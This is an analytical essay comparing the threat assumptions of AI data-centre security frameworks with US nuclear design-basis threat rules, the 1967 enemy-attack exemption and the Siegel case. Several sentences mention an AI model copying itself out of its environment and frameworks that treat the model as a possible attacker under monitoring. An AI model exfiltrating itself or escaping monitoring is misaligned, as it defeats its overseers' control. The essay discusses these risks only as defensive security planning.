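- People may enter a Red Zone unescorted only with the highest of the task force's five levels of clearance, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.
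- Every entrance and exit has a pair of interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else.
- Shielding and power filtering keep revealing signals from leaking out.

All three control what enters and leaves a room. A bribed employee would have to get past at least two of them. The doors might delay an armed team, but none of the three would stop a missile.

FAI found that existing data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals outside classified settings, and the SL5 draft fixes that. But FAI also points out that physical attack and the systems that run power and cooling matter more once capable states are among the adversaries, and the SL5 draft says much less about these. How far to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones is still an open question.

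The controls do little to protect availability, although it is a stated aim. Companies should use several suppliers where they can, which protects them against a shortage of parts. Where secrecy and availability conflict, the draft tends to put secrecy first. The encryption devices on links between sites "fail closed", meaning that a broken device cuts the connection rather than letting unprotected data through, and the draft doesn't specify how to provide spares. Chips may respond to tampering by erasing the data they hold. Both measures work well against a thief, but much less well against an attacker who wants to stop the system from working. A company may run weight enclaves at several sites and carry copies between them on encrypted drives, which would let the weights survive the loss of one building, but none of the 43 controls requires a second site.

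This criticism needs qualifying because version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues included only measures that take years to prepare, so that a company could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. The full version will build on existing US government baselines and may well take ordinary backup and recovery rules from them.

The same excuse doesn't work for military attack, since protection against bombardment takes longer to arrange than almost anything in the draft. A company would have to choose a site, decide how deep to build and how far apart to put its facilities, and make arrangements with the armed forces. It couldn't add a hundred metres of rock six months before needing it. If SL5 was meant to withstand bombardment, a draft about long lead times should include that requirement. The draft therefore appears to exclude military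 attack through its choice of controls, at least for now.

Leaving out military attack needn't be a mistake, since no company can buy an air defence system. But the paper does note other things that a private company can't do alone: it may need government help to vet its staff, the best encryption devices go only to the government and its contractors, and a scheme for trusted chip factories is closed to private firms unless they do government work. Defence against an army would be the clearest example, and could be added to the list in a sentence.

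### Leaving out the building

NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, is easier to interpret because it states its scope on the first page. It covers the computing environment, meaning the systems used to access, manage, run and store AI workloads. It excludes the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff, which a separate initiative is to address.

The draft explicitly excludes certain places rather than certain attackers. It covers a foreign spy who attacks through the network gateway, but not the same spy climbing the fence. The exclusion is therefore not evidence that NIST thinks an AI data centre can ignore physical attack. The supply chain is also officially out of scope, yet Guo and Tomlinson include a passage on supply-chain threats, in which states plant back doors in servers and chips to steal secrets or prepare sabotage.

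The draft covers criminals, industrial spies, state-sponsored groups and insiders. It counts AI agents as insiders too, because an agent that acts on its own inside the system has the access of an employee. Unlike RAND, it doesn't grade any of these attackers, so "state-sponsored" could mean a few contractors sending fraudulent emails or the best intelligence service in the world. An operator can use the draft to find weak points but not to decide how strong a defence needs to be. In the IAEA's terms, it is closer to a threat assessment than a threat definition, which is reasonable for a document meant to prepare for later guidelines. Public comments on it closed on 25 September 2026.

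Guo and Tomlinson give loss of service more attention than much of the AI security literature does. Attackers can flood a model with requests that take a lot of computation to answer. One failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, and at the largest sites some hardware fails every day. Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend spare hardware, frequent checkpoints and methods that let the surviving machines recompute only the lost work. These measures deal with failed hardware and assume the building is intact. They note that an attack on power or cooling could also stop the service, but leave that to the separate initiative as well.

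Splitting the work this way is practical because chip designers and fence designers have different expertise, but the two groups could end up designing for different attackers. A computing environment designed to resist a foreign intelligence service provides less protection if the building around it is designed only to resist burglars.

### Leaving out states

Of these documents, Anthropic's 2025 policy has the most explicit list of attackers. The policy required stronger protection for more capable models, and its third level is called ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it applied ASL-3 protection as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic's report on the decision describes the security part of ASL-3 as protecting model weights against non-state attackers.

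The policy's ASL-3 security standard had a slightly different scope. It covered hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's employees. It also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with novel methods or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The standard therefore covered an employee who steals weights to sell them, but not one working for a foreign intelligence service that specifically targets Anthropic.

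Anthropic also gave its reason, which was that it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the harm those attackers could do. A state with its own weapons laboratories presumably gains little from a model whose main danger is that it could help amateurs. The IAEA asks governments to record their reasons when they exclude a capable adversary, and among the six documents, only Anthropic's does this.

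The argument is reasonable for theft, but it doesn't apply to destruction because it concerns only what a thief could do with the weights. A government that wants to deprive a rival of a data centre gains the same from destroying it whether or not the model inside could have helped that government make a weapon. Leaving military attack out of a standard therefore requires a different justification. The argument also weakens as models improve, because a model may eventually enable even a rich state to do things it otherwise couldn't.

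Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that pausing while others continue could leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and state-backed attackers now appear mostly in the industry-wide part.

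For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends much stronger security for the industry, "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends security at about SL4, and says developers should also make a strong argument that stolen weights wouldn't make even groups backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. The research is welcome, but the plan doesn't commit the company to stopping those attackers.

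Automated AI research is also the main case for which the SL5 Task Force wants SL5. So for roughly the same kind of model, one document recommends stopping most of the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies and the other aims to stop most of their top-priority ones. This is a big disagreement, even though several Anthropic employees contributed to the SL5 draft. (OpenAI's chief information security officer did too. Contributing doesn't imply endorsing all of it.)

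Anthropic's advice also excludes some attackers regardless of their strength. It advises companies to match their security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so actors inside such a regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. This exclusion would save a great deal of money if it worked. But it relies on a judgement about intent, and a member could leave the regime far faster than its former partners could upgrade from ASL-3 to SL4.

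The 2026 advice is stricter on insiders than anything in the 2025 standard. Under it, developers at the stage of automated research should limit what every employee, including the chief executive, can do with the models.

Both versions of Anthropic's policy cover theft of model weights, and the newer one also covers modification of them. Neither makes keeping the model running a security aim, because the policy is about catastrophes that models might cause, and a destroyed data centre poses little risk of that kind unless someone steals the weights from the wreckage. The policy doesn't mention bombing for the same reason, so the omission shouldn't count as evidence that Anthropic considered a strike on its data centres and dismissed it.

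### Letting each company name its attackers

The EU takes another approach in its voluntary Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company that signs the Code must set itself a "Security Goal". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the company must specify which threat actors its security measures are meant to protect against, and must include insiders. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) notes that the measures then follow from the goal.

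Some requirements address insiders whatever the company's own goal says. ASIS International lists background checks on people who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably get it, and training in how to recognise and report an insider. Companies must also run models in isolated environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, and check training data for signs of tampering. Independent outsiders regularly review the security. The company's goal determines whether a foreign intelligence service or a foreign army counts as an attacker.

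In the IAEA's scheme the state decides which attackers an operator must withstand, but the Code leaves that decision to the operator, so IAPS's warning that private firms are likely to underspend on security fully applies. Requiring a company to list the attackers it protects against is still better than requiring nothing, because the list also shows which attackers the company doesn't protect against, though only people who are allowed to see the list can hold the company to it.

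OpenAI's published framework summarises the security framework that the company maintains under the Code, and also covers its duties under a Californian law on frontier AI. In it, OpenAI sets out to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical assets, including model weights, training data and customer data. Its measures address risks from networks, devices and personnel, and include encryption, constant monitoring and approval by more than one person. The passage that sets these goals does not specify an attacker, though the full framework may well do so.

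Outsiders, then, are excluded by omission. RAND also asks for approval by more than one person at SL3, so the measures would suit a company concerned about criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. They would also suit a company preparing for worse attackers, because every higher level includes something similar. Naming availability without naming an attacker doesn't help much, because a spare power supply and a second data centre on another continent both improve availability.

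OpenAI's older and broader policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field, and during development if the capabilities are "Critical". When OpenAI revised the policy, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked the company to discuss which threats and actors it planned to withstand and which it did not, a request inspired by Anthropic's policy. It also recommended that OpenAI have at least the option of reaching SL5, with a plan for getting there.

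On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another new version of its framework, strengthening its safeguards and monitoring its models' reasoning and tool use more closely. Much of this effort treats the model itself as the possible attacker. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against misaligned models to overlap substantially with defences against states. The overlap disappears when a state wants to destroy a data centre, but their expectation seems right for theft, because a network that a model can't escape from is also hard for a spy to get weights out of.

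## How nuclear security defines its design-basis threat

AI companies largely choose for themselves which attackers to plan for, but the US government makes that choice for nuclear power plants. It gives operators a design-basis threat (DBT), a description of the adversaries that a site's protection must defeat. Operators plan their fences, alarms and guard forces around the DBT, and inspectors test these defences against it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, requires operators to defend against the DBT "with high assurance".

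The design-basis threat comes from reactor safety. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) explains that engineers already had the "design-basis accident", which a plant must survive without losing any system that public safety depends on. The NRC adopted a similar concept for attackers in the 1970s. The analogy is imperfect because attackers, unlike accidents, can study a plant's defences and pick the worst-defended part.

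### From a national assessment to a threat for one site

The IAEA sets out five steps for governments. Its guidance isn't binding, but the agency says the vast majority of its member states have adopted it in their national regulations.

1. The government decides who assesses threats, who writes the DBT and what operators must do with it.
2. The assessing bodies list possible adversaries, using intelligence, public sources and past incidents, including some at sites that have nothing to do with nuclear power. They discard reports they don't believe, describe each remaining adversary, and check whether its abilities matter for the targets in question.
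3. The authority that writes the DBT chooses which adversaries to cover and fixes their attributes, such as numbers, skills, weapons and inside help. The state plans separately for the adversaries left out.
4. The regulator gives the DBT to operators. Each operator works out how such adversaries might attack its own site and designs protection to stop them.
5. The authorities review the assessment and the DBT on a regular cycle, after an incident, or when the threat changes. If a new threat is urgent, they and the operators deal with it straight away and revise the DBT later.

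Suppose a national assessment finds a gang that hijacks lorries, an armed extremist group and a hostile air force. The gang is a credible threat, but mainly to fuel shipments, so the authority might include it in the transport DBT and omit it from the reactor DBT. The extremists' numbers, skills and weapons would probably go into the reactor DBT. The air force is far more dangerous than either, but no plant operator can fight it, so the authority might leave it to the state's contingency plan.

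A state can write separate threats for theft and sabotage, and for different kinds of site. The IAEA also lets it consider a facility's design and location, how cautious the government needs to be to keep public confidence, and the resources of the state and the operator. A government can therefore follow this guidance and still set a lower DBT because the operator has less money. American law, at least as written, is stricter about cost.

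A DBT suits rules that specify a result and let the operator choose the method, an approach the IAEA associates with high-consequence sites. For lower-risk uses of radioactive material, a government may instead write a "representative threat statement", which the regulator uses to set specific requirements for operators to follow. Compliance with such requirements is easier to inspect, but they can be too detailed. Kirkham and Kuperman report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Department of Defense for prescribing even the height and material of fences at nuclear weapons sites, leaving little room for alternatives.

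### The public text of the American rule

The American DBT is in *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually cited as 10 CFR 73.1. For radiological sabotage, the threat has five parts:

- an attack from outside
- an internal threat
- a bomb in a land vehicle
- a bomb in a boat
- a cyber attack

The outside attackers may use open violence, stealth or deception, and may come in one or more groups through one or more entrances. They are well trained, including in military skills, willing to kill or die, and know enough to find the equipment they need. An insider may pass them information or actively take part. The attackers carry weapons and explosives by hand and may travel by land or water, and a bomb attack may coincide with the assault.

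The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced this version of the rule, describes these attackers as a composite of features from different adversaries. The DBT rule doesn't depend on the attackers' nationality or on who sent them, although a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses operators from designing against enemies of the United States. Apart from the cyber attack, almost everything in the DBT either starts inside the site or reaches it over land or water. The text doesn't mention aircraft or missiles.

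The code uses almost identical words to set out a second threat, the theft or diversion of material suited to nuclear weapons. According to the NRC, the legal requirements are the same for both threats, and the differences are in secret guidance on how to meet them. Power reactors must protect only against sabotage, because their spent fuel is too big, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. The fuel plants that hold the most sensitive material must protect against both threats.

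The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 briefing for Congress, defines radiological sabotage as a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. An attack that only stopped the plant producing electricity wouldn't qualify. Security measures designed around the DBT therefore protect the public from radiation, and they protect the power supply only where the same measures happen to do both.

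The public text also leaves out the size of the threat. The NRC lists specific weapons and similar details in secret "adversary characteristics documents", which it can revise without amending the rule as long as the changes stay within the rule's wording. Some members of the public complained that this amounted to making rules in secret. The NRC replied that the public text contains every legal requirement and that the secret documents are only guidance. That may be legally sound, but outsiders can learn very little from a phrase such as "suitable weapons". RAND's attacker categories for AI, by contrast, include budgets and staff numbers.

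### From the 1979 rule to the 2007 rule

NRC regulations have included DBTs since 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC reviewed them with intelligence agencies, police and the industry, and on 29 April 2003 it ordered operators to prepare for a stronger adversary. Operators had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles further from the plant, screen staff more thoroughly and coordinate better with police and the armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC described the new DBT as the largest reasonable threat that a private guard force should have to face under existing law.

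Those orders applied only to existing operators. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the DBT by a formal rule and to consider twelve factors, but didn't require it to include any of them in the rule. The table shows what the NRC did about each.

| Factor Congress listed | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| The events of 11 September 2001 | Added attackers who will kill or be killed, in several groups and at several entry points |
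| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents |
| Large numbers of attackers in coordinated teams | Added multiple groups; kept the total number secret |
| Help from several employees | Removed wording that implied a single insider |
| Suicide attacks | Made explicit an assumption it had held since the first DBTs |
| Threats by water and air | Added boats and boat bombs; left out aircraft |
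| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons; extended vehicle bombs to boats |
| Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added knowledge of the right equipment and locations |
| Fires, especially long ones | Left out, because a fire is a result of an attack and not a feature of an attacker; dealt with by separate orders |
| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Issued a separate order and planned a further rule |
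| Emergency planning around the site | Left out; improved through separate measures |
| Theft or diversion of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

The NRC published its proposal in November 2005 and received 919 comments. About 820 of them supported steel barriers, or something similar, to protect plants from aircraft. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, had petitioned for such barriers in 2004. The NRC rejected the barriers, and the final rule took effect on 18 April 2007.

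To decide how many attackers to assume, NRC staff studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. They also looked at attacks on protected sites and at terrorists' own training manuals. They considered tactics that potential adversaries had used, discussed or trained for, and then asked other federal agencies to review the results. The NRC says it didn't try to cover the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine.

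Even with good data, planners have to decide what counts as one attack. Critics wanted the DBT to match the 19 hijackers of 2001. The NRC noted that the government's terrorism report for that year described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act of terrorism by four teams. Counting four attacks gives much smaller groups than counting one. No statistical method settles which count a power plant should use, and the NRC says the disagreement was only one part of its analysis.

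The upper limit of the DBT depends instead on what a private security force can reasonably defend against. The NRC applied this test to aircraft and concluded that stopping one requires military weapons such as air-defence missiles. It said these are the Department of Defense's responsibility and pointed to better airport and airline security as protection the government was already providing. It insisted that it wasn't dismissing the danger.

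The argument continued after 2007. In January 2009 NRC staff proposed adding further capabilities to the secret part of the DBT. The Congressional Research Service, citing news reports, says the proposal failed on a 2–2 vote of the commissioners, with one seat vacant.

### Testing a plant with a mock attack

Because the DBT describes an opponent, a regulator can test whether a plant could stop a similar one. In a "force-on-force" exercise, a mock adversary force starts outside the plant and tries to reach its most sensitive area and simulate damage to a set of key safety components. The 2005 Act requires the NRC to hold these exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Plants must also test their own security forces every year, according to Physics Today's *Are US reactors vulnerable to terrorists?* (2013).

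The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC carried out 23 such inspections in 2012, 22 of them at power plants. Eleven found performance deficiencies, mostly of low significance. In one exercise, the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete set of vital components. The NRC says a plant must promptly add security measures when an exercise shows that its protection is inadequate.

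One such result in 23 is a decent record, though not obviously "high assurance", and a single year is too short to establish a rate. The exercises also test plants only against the threat in the DBT. If that threat is too weak, a plant can pass every exercise and still be vulnerable to a realistic attack.

How well an exercise tests a plant's security also depends on who plays the attackers. Since October 2004 the NRC has used a specially trained mock attack force. At the time of the 2007 rule, Wackenhut managed this force and also supplied many of the guards at American nuclear plants. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since Wackenhut might be testing its own guards. The NRC acknowledged that people might perceive a conflict, but answered that it designed, ran and judged the exercises itself, that the force included officers from outside Wackenhut, and that nobody took part in a mock attack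 on the plant where they normally worked.

For all their limits, these exercises give nuclear regulators a kind of evidence that RAND didn't have for its security levels.

### Delay, response and the missile

A mock attack tests one plan on one day. Security engineers compare designs on paper using a standard calculation, shown here with invented numbers.

Suppose a fence alarm detects intruders who still need eight minutes to get through the remaining barriers and damage their target. The guards need five minutes to arrive in strength, so they can interrupt the attack with three minutes to spare. If the first working alarm is instead on an inner door, when the intruders need only four more minutes, the guards arrive a minute too late, even though the barriers and response time are the same. Delaying intruders before they are detected doesn't help the guards arrive in time.

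No alarm or guard force works every time, so the next stage uses probabilities. Suppose sensors detect intruders early enough in 95 per cent of attacks, and in 95 per cent of those cases the alarm gets the guards there in time. The probability of interruption is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. The guards then have to win. If they would defeat the attackers 80 per cent of the time, the probability of neutralisation is 0.8. The effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two:

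0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The site would stop 72 per cent of such attacks. Better alarms alone could not raise that figure above 80 per cent, because guards who always arrived in time would still lose one fight in five.

The DBT determines which attackers the guards face in this calculation. Against a larger team than the DBT describes, the same guards might win only 40 per cent of the time, and effectiveness would fall to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 without any change to the site. To interpret the figure of 72 per cent, a reader therefore needs to know which attackers the engineers assumed.

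The timing also shows why theft and sabotage can require different design-basis threats. A thief has to escape after reaching the target, while a saboteur who is willing to die does not. In the first example, the intruders need eight minutes to reach and damage the target. Suppose a thief also takes eight minutes to reach the material, then needs six more to leave. Guards who arrive after ten minutes are too late to prevent sabotage but still have four minutes to stop a theft. Kirkham and Kuperman say the NRC believes that theft demands more capable attackers for this reason. They also describe how the Department of Energy, which runs the sites that make and maintain American nuclear weapons, sets different goals for different targets. Its guards must keep attackers from touching a weapon. For weapons-usable material at a fixed site, they must deny attackers enough time to complete a malicious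 act and be ready to recover any material that is taken.

None of this works against a missile. A missile flies over the fence and barriers without being delayed and does its damage on arrival, so the probability of interruption is zero. Multiplying that by any probability of neutralisation still gives zero, even with twice as many guards. Radar might give several minutes' warning, but the guards have no weapon that can stop a missile, so they could only take cover or help others do so.

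A similar calculation for an air-defence battery, with radar for detection and interceptors for response, would measure a military unit's performance rather than the plant operator's. The NRC also saw a timing problem with putting such weapons at power plants. Someone would have to confirm that an approaching aircraft was hostile, and a private company would need permission to fire, all before the aircraft arrived.

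An operator can limit the damage after an impact. In 2002 the NRC ordered every nuclear power plant to develop strategies for dealing with large fires and explosions from any cause, including an aircraft crash. Under a rule published in 2009, designers of new reactors must show that if a large commercial aircraft hits the plant, either the reactor core stays cool or the containment structure around it stays intact. They must show something similar for spent fuel. The NRC imposed both requirements without adding aircraft to the DBT. A regulator can therefore require a plant to survive some effects of an attack that its operator isn't required to stop.

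### Different threats for similar material

Kirkham and Kuperman compare how the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense set their design-basis threats (DBTs). All three start from the same national intelligence estimates and follow similar procedures, but they arrive at different requirements. As a result, two sites with identical or equivalent nuclear material can have different levels of protection because different agencies oversee them. The NRC also exempts research and test reactors from its DBT. Kirkham and Kuperman accept a lower standard for sabotage at these reactors, because it would do far less harm than at a power plant. They do not accept one for theft, because a thief could do the same damage with the material wherever it came from.

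Kirkham and Kuperman allow that different design-basis threats would make sense if the government knew reliably which successful attacks would do the most harm or which sites terrorists would choose, or if public forces made up whatever protection a private operator lacked. They think none of these conditions holds. Stolen material might never become a working bomb, so theft doesn't necessarily have a worse expected outcome than sabotage at a power reactor. Governments have a long history of failing to predict surprise attacks. Kirkham and Kuperman also say that in many cases public forces don't make up the difference.

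Their remedy is one DBT for every site where an attack could be catastrophic, public or private. A private company wouldn't have to meet the whole threat alone, because the NRC could assign a smaller part of it to the operator and a larger part to government forces. In 2007 the GAO made a narrower recommendation, a common DBT for the Department of Energy and NRC sites that hold the most sensitive material.

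The other main criticism is that the NRC cuts the threat to what its licensees can afford. Kirkham and Kuperman point out that the NRC's intelligence staff proposed including certain weapons in the revised DBT, but the NRC omitted them from the final version after the industry commented. The NRC also reduced the size of the vehicle bomb after the industry argued that the original wasn't "reasonable or practical" to defend against. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied that existing structures already protected reactors against one of the omitted weapons. Kirkham and Kuperman answer that if plants could already cope with the weapon, the NRC had no reason to drop it when the industry complained.

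These events show that the industry had influence, but they don't prove that cost was the NRC's reason, since operators may also object to a requirement because it is technically or legally unworkable. The criticism is easier to defend as a point about method, because if an authority lowers its description of the attackers to match the available defences, the DBT no longer shows how much protection is missing. Kirkham and Kuperman would rather describe the credible threat in full and then decide who pays for protection against it.

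They found the alternatives to a DBT no better. In game theory, for example, attackers choose the target with the best expected result for them, and defenders allocate spending to reduce the best result available to attackers. This accounts for attackers who adapt, which the accident analogy does not. But the government would have to estimate each attack's chance of success, its consequences and how much particular terrorists value those consequences. The method also usually assumes that terrorists know the defences perfectly, although governments try hard to keep them secret.

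### The NRC's answer

The NRC had already denied in its 2007 notice that cost sets the DBT. It agreed that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. It said the limit on the DBT comes from its threat assessments, its experience and the law on private guards, who generally can't have the most powerful weapons. The NRC argued that it would be unreasonable to set a threat that guards could defeat only with weapons they aren't allowed to have.

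The NRC did say that cost may be a consideration in its guidance on how operators should meet the rule, including the documents on adversary characteristics, which also list the specific weapons. Its denial may be accurate, but because those documents are secret, outsiders can't verify that cost affects only the choice of defences and never the strength of the attacker.

The NRC said that most research reactors hold limited amounts of material in a form that is hard to handle or disperse, and that other security rules apply to them. Where this is true, it is a reasonable case for lighter protection. But it doesn't fully answer Kirkham and Kuperman, whose complaint is about sites where a theft would be just as serious as elsewhere.

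Some critics wanted federal guards at nuclear plants. The NRC estimated that this would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and might well cost over $1 billion a year. It also warned of confusion in an emergency if the company were responsible for reactor safety and the government for security. It preferred to keep private guards inside the plant and bring in police or the National Guard outside it when necessary.

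When Kirkham and Kuperman's paper came out, the Nuclear Energy Institute dismissed it as a graduate research assistant's work, done without access to confidential information. It told Physics Today that the industry had spent more than $2 billion on security upgrades since 2001 and employed 60 per cent more guards. These figures show considerable effort but not whether the DBT is strong enough. Robert Lewis, the NRC's director of preparedness and response, cited the regular tests and said the NRC worked with the aviation authorities, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense against air attack. Kuperman maintained that the government doesn't supply the protection that operators are excused from providing.

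That dispute is hard to resolve partly because the NRC declined to draw a clear line between the operator's responsibilities and the government's. In 2007 it called such a line "neither possible nor desirable" and said it preferred to encourage overlapping plans. If an attack is stronger than the DBT, the NRC expects guards to resist as well as they can, with gradually declining effectiveness, while state and federal authorities send whatever help is needed. This is sensible for a raid by a somewhat larger team than planners assumed, because the guards are already there and can hold out for a while. It is much less reassuring for an attack from the air, which guards can't delay until help arrives, so the outcome depends on whether the government has already put a defence in place.

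## Why US nuclear rules leave out attack by an enemy state

US law doesn't require nuclear operators to take any special measures against enemies of the United States. This exemption is a single sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*) and is about a decade older than the first DBT.

### The wording of 10 CFR 50.13

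The sentence applies to anyone seeking a licence, or an amendment to one, to build and run a reactor or certain other nuclear plants. A companion rule, 10 CFR 52.10, gives the same relief to applicants who use the newer licensing route for standard reactor designs.

An applicant need not provide "design features or other measures" against an enemy, so the exemption covers guards and procedures as well as structures. But it covers only measures "for the specific purpose" of such protection. The applicant must still build a thick containment building, which would help against a bomb, because its main purpose is to hold in radioactivity after an accident. The exemption also covers protection against "the effects of" an attack, so an applicant need not take special measures to limit the damage from an attack or to stop one.

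The exclusion in the Code of Federal Regulations covers "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage" by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". It doesn't define "enemy", require a declared war or set a minimum strength for the attacker. Read literally, it covers a lone saboteur as well as an air force, and "other person" could include a terrorist group with no state behind it. The exclusion as written is therefore much wider than military attack and includes covert state operations.

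A final clause covers American weapons used in the country's defence, such as an interceptor missile that falls on the plant. The enemy's act must be "directed against the facility", so neither clause literally covers an enemy missile that was aimed at a nearby air base and hit the plant instead. The reasons for the rule would surely apply to that missile too.

### Turkey Point and the threat from Cuba

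Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because Cuba might bomb the reactors. In *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge McGowan (1968) quotes his argument that the relevant probability of attack was that between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors, rather than that in 1967.

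The hearing board, made up of a federal examiner and two technical experts, admitted Siegel to the proceeding and asked the AEC whether it should consider enemy attack. Six days later the AEC told the board not to. It enclosed a proposed rule it had approved on 9 February 1967, the day before the board heard the parties' arguments on Siegel's request.

The AEC said the rule only put its existing practice into writing. That may well be true, since its detailed regulations had never called for an inquiry into enemy attack. But the rule settled the general question while Siegel was waiting for an answer to his objection. The board then refused to let him question witnesses about enemy attack and approved the construction permits. The AEC adopted the rule in September 1967, and Siegel challenged both the permits and the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington.

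The law forbade the AEC to license a plant that would harm the common defence or public health and safety. Siegel argued that a reactor within reach of Cuban bombers might do either, but he lost on both grounds in August 1968. McGowan held that Congress had used "common defence" to mean keeping nuclear material available to the armed forces and out of the wrong hands, and keeping secrets from disloyal people. It had used "health and safety" to mean protecting workers and neighbours from accidents. An applicant therefore had to show that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984.

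The court decided only that the AEC was allowed to ignore enemy attack, given the unusually broad powers Congress had granted it. It didn't decide that the AEC had to, or that doing so was wise.

Siegel also relied on the insurance and government indemnity scheme that Congress had set up in 1957 for nuclear accidents, which a congressional committee had expected to cover some acts of sabotage. McGowan thought this gave Siegel's argument very little support. The scheme excluded claims arising from an act of war. If an enemy bombed a plant, people living nearby therefore couldn't count on the plant being designed to withstand the attack or on the scheme to compensate them.

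### The AEC's four reasons

The AEC explained the exclusion twice in 1967, in its August order on Turkey Point and in the notice that accompanied the final rule. McGowan summarises the order and quotes the notice at length. The two documents contain four reasons, some of which remain more convincing than others.

The AEC's main technical reason for leaving out enemy attack was practicability. It doubted that anyone, least of all a civilian company, could predict how an enemy would attack, and it thought that designing a reactor against "the full range of the modern arsenal of weapons" was not practicable. It was plainly right about the full range, which in 1967 included nuclear warheads, but a plant might still be able to protect itself against weapons at the lower end.

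McGowan treated the choice as all or nothing. He reasoned that if the AEC had to consider enemy attack, every applicant would have to prove its plant adequately protected for its entire life against the various attacks a foreign enemy might make. In his reading, the AEC had decided that this burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy. He didn't discuss a lighter duty, such as assessing how well the reactor would withstand one specified weapon.

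The AEC also regarded defence against foreign enemies as the government's task. It pointed to the armed forces and the internal security agencies, and said that other structures vital to the economy faced the same risk, which the whole nation shared. The argument is partly that the armed forces have the weapons, and partly that one company's customers shouldn't have to pay for defending the country. Both points are strong, but the comparison with other industries is weaker, because bombing a steelworks doesn't spread radioactivity over the next town. The AEC also attached no condition to the exemption, so an operator has it whether or not any air defence covers the plant.

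Secrecy was another reason for the exclusion. Much of the relevant information was classified, and the AEC thought it undesirable to discuss the rest in public proceedings. Secrecy does little to justify the exclusion now, because regulators could examine the question in private, as the NRC later did with the details of the DBT.

The last reason concerned licensing hearings. The AEC argued that enemy attack was legally irrelevant to a licence, so refusing to let Siegel ask about it couldn't have denied him a fair hearing. McGowan agreed, and observed that Siegel's procedural complaint restated his main argument. Considering the issue at hearings would also have been difficult in practice, though the judgment doesn't dwell on this. A three-member board would have had to weigh evidence about Cuba's intentions up to 2011, and boards at other plants might have reached different conclusions from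 the same evidence. These difficulties are a good reason to have one general rule, but they don't establish what the rule should be. The AEC wrote its rule after taking written comments. It refused Siegel a public hearing and offered him a meeting with its director of regulation, which he didn't take up.

### When the enemy might be a terrorist

The 1967 rule, 10 CFR 50.13, suited a time when the obvious enemy was a government with bombers. In November 1972, three hijackers made an airliner circle the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash it into the plant unless they got what they wanted. Deinken reports in *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* that the plant had to suspend operations, although the AEC maintained that a crash could not have caused an atomic explosion and might have released only a little radiation. The wording of the rule did not make clear whether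 such men counted as an enemy of the United States.

After an intruder got into a nuclear plant and extremists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the NRC decided to require barriers against vehicles. The industry argued that 10 CFR 50.13 exempted it from building them. The NRC answered in 1994 that a vehicle barrier was far more practical than a defence against missiles, and that the exemption only relieved companies of work that belonged to the armed forces. Judges Hall and Thomas (2009) describe this answer in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, a case about the later DBT. The NRC thus used practicability, previously an argument for the exemption, to limit it.

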